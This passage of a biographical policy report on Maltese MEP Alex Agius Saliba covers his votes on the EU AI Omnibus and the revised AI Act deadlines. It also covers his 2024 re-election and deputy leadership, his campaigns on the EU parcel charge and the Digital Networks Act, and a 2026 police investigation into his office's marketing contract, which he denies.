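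Parliament and Council negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Agius Saliba again voted in favour, as did 113 others in his group, while 4 of its members voted against and 11 abstained, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Szczepanski (2026) reported in *AI Omnibus* that the French Socialists largely withheld their support. Most of the abstentions across the Parliament came from groups to the right of the EPP.

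The Council of the EU adopted the law on 29 June, the date on its *Voting result* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before the original deadline for most high-risk systems.

| | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | Commission's proposal | Parliament's position, March 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | When standards are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
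| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | When standards are ready, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on nudifier systems | None | None | Yes | From 2 December 2026 |

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives the high-risk dates in the final column. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a note by the law firm Abreu Advogados, gives the date for the ban, and iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* gives the date for marking. The law also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

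The final law delays the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months, which goes against the central demand of the November letter. It also changes the definition of "safety component", despite the group's opposition. An AI feature in a product no longer counts as one if it only assists the user or improves performance and its failure would endanger nobody. Machinery makers need to follow only the safety rules for their sector, which is part of what DIGITALEUROPE wanted.

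The group got more of what it wanted on other points. Companies may process personal data to correct bias only when strictly necessary, and they must still register their systems, though they can provide less information. The Parliament's summary of the law lists no change to Article 27, the group's red line.

Agius Saliba may have decided this was the best deal available. Fixed dates partly addressed the complaint in the letter about legal uncertainty, and the bans on abusive images were new protections. He may also simply have followed his group, most of which voted the same way. He nonetheless accepted a delay that he and his co-signatories had firmly opposed in November.

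### Advanced AI and human control

In these statements, Agius Saliba does not discuss the risk that people could lose control of advanced AI. The closest passage, in his 2020 report, concerns consumers' ability to challenge mistakes and have automated decisions corrected. When he spoke broadly of "great risks" in 2024, he mentioned individuals, democracy and European values but not loss of control.

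The laws he voted for address the most capable models. The AI Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its preamble lists problems of human control among the risks to consider. The omnibus gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, more power over systems built on general-purpose models when the same company or corporate group develops both. The office can also inspect companies on site. Agius Saliba supported these provisions as parts of much larger laws, so his votes do not show how seriously he takes the risk of losing control of AI.

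## Re-election, Maltese consumer causes and the Labour deputy leadership

Agius Saliba won a second term in the European Parliament in June 2024 with 63,899 first-preference votes, a Labour record for a European election. Three months later the party's delegates made him a deputy leader, and he has held both positions since. In 2026 he took up two consumer disputes, one over parcel charges and one over telecoms law, and argued in both that new EU rules could leave Maltese consumers worse off.

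### The 2024 election

Agius Saliba beat Miriam Dalli's 2019 record by 461 votes. Roberta Metsola received 87,473 votes, well above both totals. The Nationalist Simon Busuttil had set the previous record for any Maltese candidate in 2009, with 68,782 votes, according to The Malta Independent's *Roberta Metsola smashes Simon Busuttil's vote record with 81,130 votes* (2024).

Agius Saliba's first-preference votes more than tripled in 2024, from the 18,808 that BusinessNow.mt's *Key takeaways from the MEP 2024 elections* gives for 2019. The University of Malta's *MEP Elections 2019* shows that he took his seat that year with 35,823 votes at the 39th count. Nearly half of those were transfers from other candidates. In 2024 he passed the quota on first preferences alone, with about 25,000 votes to spare. The largest share of his transfers went to his Labour colleague Daniel Attard, who also won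 a seat.

Labour as a whole did badly, losing one of its four seats. It won 45.26% of the vote to the Nationalists' 42.02%, and each party took three seats, according to the European Parliament's *Breakdown of national parties and political groups*. MaltaToday's *Shockwaves inside Labour as fabled supermajority is decimated to 8,500* describes the party's reaction.

Agius Saliba won more than half of Labour's first preferences. He was its only returning MEP, so he probably picked up votes that had gone to Dalli and other colleagues in 2019. His total is therefore weak evidence of what voters thought about chargers or online platforms.

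His campaign had changed since 2019, when he promised to speak for hunters and did not mention consumer law. In MaltaToday's *The Q&A*, he made five pledges and invited voters to judge him by them. They covered "digital rights to safeguard consumers and minors", workers' right to uninterrupted rest, excessive profits on essential goods, Maltese identity and heritage, and the quality of life of disadvantaged people. He also said he had asked the Commission to investigate artificial increases in food prices.

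### The contest for deputy leader

Labour has two deputy leaders. One handles parliamentary affairs and becomes deputy prime minister when the party is in government, while the other handles party affairs, meaning its internal organisation. Dom Mintoff, a former prime minister, created the party affairs post to block an ambitious MP, according to MaltaToday's *Are political parties becoming irrelevant?*. The post also helped keep the party distinct from the government when someone from outside Malta's parliament held it.

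Labour has repeatedly changed its position on whether sitting politicians may hold the party post. In 2016 Joseph Muscat, then leader, had the statute changed so that a minister could take it. His successor, Robert Abela, restored the ban in 2020 but wanted to lift it again in 2024.

Abela's reversal followed a bid for the vacant post by Jason Micallef, a former secretary general of the party. MaltaToday's *Labour delegates today decide whether MPs can run for deputy leader* reported that Abela considered Micallef divisive and wanted a prominent figure to run against him. MaltaToday's *Jason Micallef withdraws from deputy leadership race* reported that Micallef then met Abela and Agius Saliba and withdrew. He became a "special delegate" who would report on how the government was carrying out its manifesto. Agius Saliba publicly backed the rule change that would let him stand.

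Some in the party objected to the change. Josianne Cutajar, who had served with him as a Labour MEP, said the job needed someone's "undivided attention". Alex Sciberras, a former mayor, warned against spreading the party's resources more thinly. Agius Saliba later told MaltaToday that he too had been sceptical, but had accepted the case for the strongest possible leadership team. Delegates approved the change in August at a conference closed to the media.

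He was the only candidate in September. The Malta Independent's *Ian Borg, Agius Saliba elected as PL Deputy Leaders* (2024) reported 635 votes for him and 53 against, with 28 abstentions and 5 invalid votes. Labour's figure of 92.3% excludes the abstentions and invalid votes, and his share is 88% when they are included.

Agius Saliba ran unopposed, so the vote could show only that delegates accepted him. In the same round of voting, the race for party president was contested, and Sciberras beat Abela's preferred candidate by 14 votes, according to MaltaToday's *Party delegates elect Ian Borg and Alex Agius Saliba*.

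Labour won the general election of May 2026 with 51.77% of first-count votes, according to the Electoral Commission's *General Election 2026* (2026). In the confirmation vote that followed, Agius Saliba received 91.6%, close to his 2024 result but the lowest of the three leaders' figures. Abela received 95.3% and Borg 97.7%, The Malta Independent reported.

### Two jobs in two countries

Before his election as deputy leader, Agius Saliba said the post was not full-time and that a good team mattered more. He told MaltaToday that he would spend three days a week in Brussels and four in Malta. The party's chief executive holds the only paid post in its administration, according to MaltaToday's *Alex Agius Saliba will not contest next general election*. That job went to Leonid McKay, Agius Saliba's 2024 campaign manager, whom he had proposed.

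When he agreed to stand, he also set the condition that he would not run in the next general election. He ruled out entering Malta's parliament by co-option too, saying he owed his voters a full term in the European Parliament. He was still an MEP in November 2026, six months after that election.

As deputy leader he said he wanted Labour to criticise its own government more. In his first speech, reported in Diacono's *Daqshekk Prosit Ministru?* for Lovin Malta, he compared the party to a good parent who tells a child about to go out in stained clothes to change. He also wanted discussions on ONE, the party broadcaster where he once worked, to include people who do more than praise ministers. His reason was partly electoral, since he thought constant congratulation put off people who had stopped voting.

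When journalists asked Agius Saliba whether he was acting for Muscat, whom he had invited to his campaign launch, he replied that he was "no one's proxy", according to MaltaToday's *Asked about Joseph Muscat, Alex Agius Saliba says he’s nobody’s proxy*. During that campaign, prosecutors charged Muscat with corruption over a hospitals contract. Muscat denies wrongdoing. Agius Saliba criticised the timing of the inquiry that led to the charges, but said he would not comment on the case itself.

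He had already differed with Abela on a sensitive vote in July 2024, when he and Attard abstained on Metsola's re-election as president of the European Parliament. Abela supported her.

### The €3 charge on small parcels

Until July 2026, parcels worth up to €150 entered the EU free of customs duty. The EU now charges €3 on each type of item in such a parcel, so a shirt and a phone case ordered together cost an extra €6. The EU plans to replace this temporary flat rate with ordinary customs duties.

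The EU's main reason is competition. A European shop that imported shirts in bulk paid duty on them, while a seller in China who posted them one at a time paid nothing. The exemption also gave sellers a reason to declare falsely low values or split orders into several parcels. About 4.6 billion low-value parcels arrived in 2024, 91% of them from China, and customs officers can inspect very few of them for unsafe goods.

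Agius Saliba accepts the aim of protecting European sellers but says the charge burdens Malta and other islands most. In July 2026 he wrote to the EU's trade commissioner that Temu and similar platforms were avoiding the charge by opening distribution centres in Germany, France, Spain and Italy. A shopper in Malta could therefore pay up to 50% more than one in Sicily for the same product, according to Illum's *Alex Agius Saliba jqajjem tħassib dwar tariffi ġodda fuq xiri online f'Malta*. He added that online shopping is essential for the Maltese because they have fewer cheap shops nearby.

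The 50% figure is possible only for very cheap goods. A €3 charge adds 50% to the price of a €6 item but 10% to the price of a €30 one. The comparison also assumes that the Sicilian's order comes from a warehouse inside the EU and the Maltese customer's order comes from China. Goods cleared in Italy can go to Malta without further duty, so the difference depends on whether platforms offer Maltese customers their European stock and what they charge for delivery.

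The EU can also answer that the rate is the same in every member country. The policy encourages some of what Agius Saliba calls avoidance, because a platform that fills a European warehouse has to import the goods in bulk and pay the normal duty. Exempting Malta would also be difficult, because sellers could clear parcels there and send them on to the rest of the EU.

He took the complaint to the Parliament's Petitions Committee, asking for an investigation into whether Maltese consumers pay more than those in larger countries, and for suitable measures if they do. Illum's *Alex Agius Saliba jikseb appoġġ biex it-tariffa ta’ €3 fuq Temu* reported on 5 November that the committee's coordinators, who represent the political groups, had agreed unanimously to put the petition on the agenda for January 2027. They did not rule on whether he was right. The committee can press the Commission for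 an answer, but it cannot change the duty.

### The Digital Networks Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Networks Act, a new EU telecoms law, in January 2026. The Commission argues that Europe's telecoms market is still split along national lines, which makes it harder for operators to grow and to pay for fibre and 5G networks. The proposal would let a company register in one country and offer services across the EU. It would also give operators longer rights to use radio frequencies, so they have more time to recover their investment. Finally, it would set out a plan for replacing copper lines with fibre.

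Agius Saliba negotiates on the proposal for his group in the Internal Market Committee. He tabled 342 amendments, according to The Malta Independent's *MEP Alex Agius Saliba warns EU telecom law could mean higher prices* (2026). He mainly objects that the law would reduce the powers of the national authorities that oversee telecoms companies. He argues that with weaker regulators, companies could compete less fairly, raise prices and let their service decline. He said that many of the complaints he receives from Maltese citizens are about telecoms providers, and that these companies often try to "bend the rules".

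He also thinks the Commission wants a few large European operators to dominate the market, and he opposes giving it a veto over merger decisions. Other amendments would extend consumer protection to small businesses, strengthen the rights of disabled customers and give more weight to emergency calls.

The effect on customers depends on which companies merge. If a Maltese operator merged with an Italian one, customers in Malta would have as many providers as before, and the larger company might find it easier to invest. But Malta has only three operators, so a merger between two of them would leave customers with two. His warning about prices is most convincing for such mergers. The Commission's argument about scale is more convincing for cross-border mergers, though customers would still need a regulator strong enough to stop a big company from overcharging.

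He may have limited influence on the law because the Industry Committee, where he lost his substitute seat in 2024, usually handles telecoms legislation. His amendments probably go into an opinion for that committee. The Commission's text may also change before it becomes law, so the prediction of higher prices applies to only one version of it.

### The police investigation

Maltese police questioned Agius Saliba about his office's 2020 marketing contract on 18 September 2026. Illum reported that police had arrested and questioned four other people the day before, but did not say that they had arrested him.

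The Parliament's requirement of three quotations for contracts above €60,000 only works if the offers are independent, and investigators are checking whether they were. Even if some quotations shared a source, that would not by itself show who arranged it or whether Agius Saliba knew about it.

He denies any wrongdoing. He says his office first hired the company directly, on a contract below the €60,000 limit, and asked three companies to quote for the rest of his term when that contract expired. He also says the Parliament has received evidence that the company did all the work. That evidence would address a suspicion that the company was paid public money for work it didn't do, but the police are also looking into how it won the contract. Two former owners also deny the allegations and say the company competed on the same terms as the others.

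Illum's article cites no evidence for his claim of a political frame-up that began with a complaint from Metsola's office. Her spokesman denied the claim and said confidentiality rules prevented her from commenting further on possible investigations. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no reports of charges against Agius Saliba or anyone else in the case.
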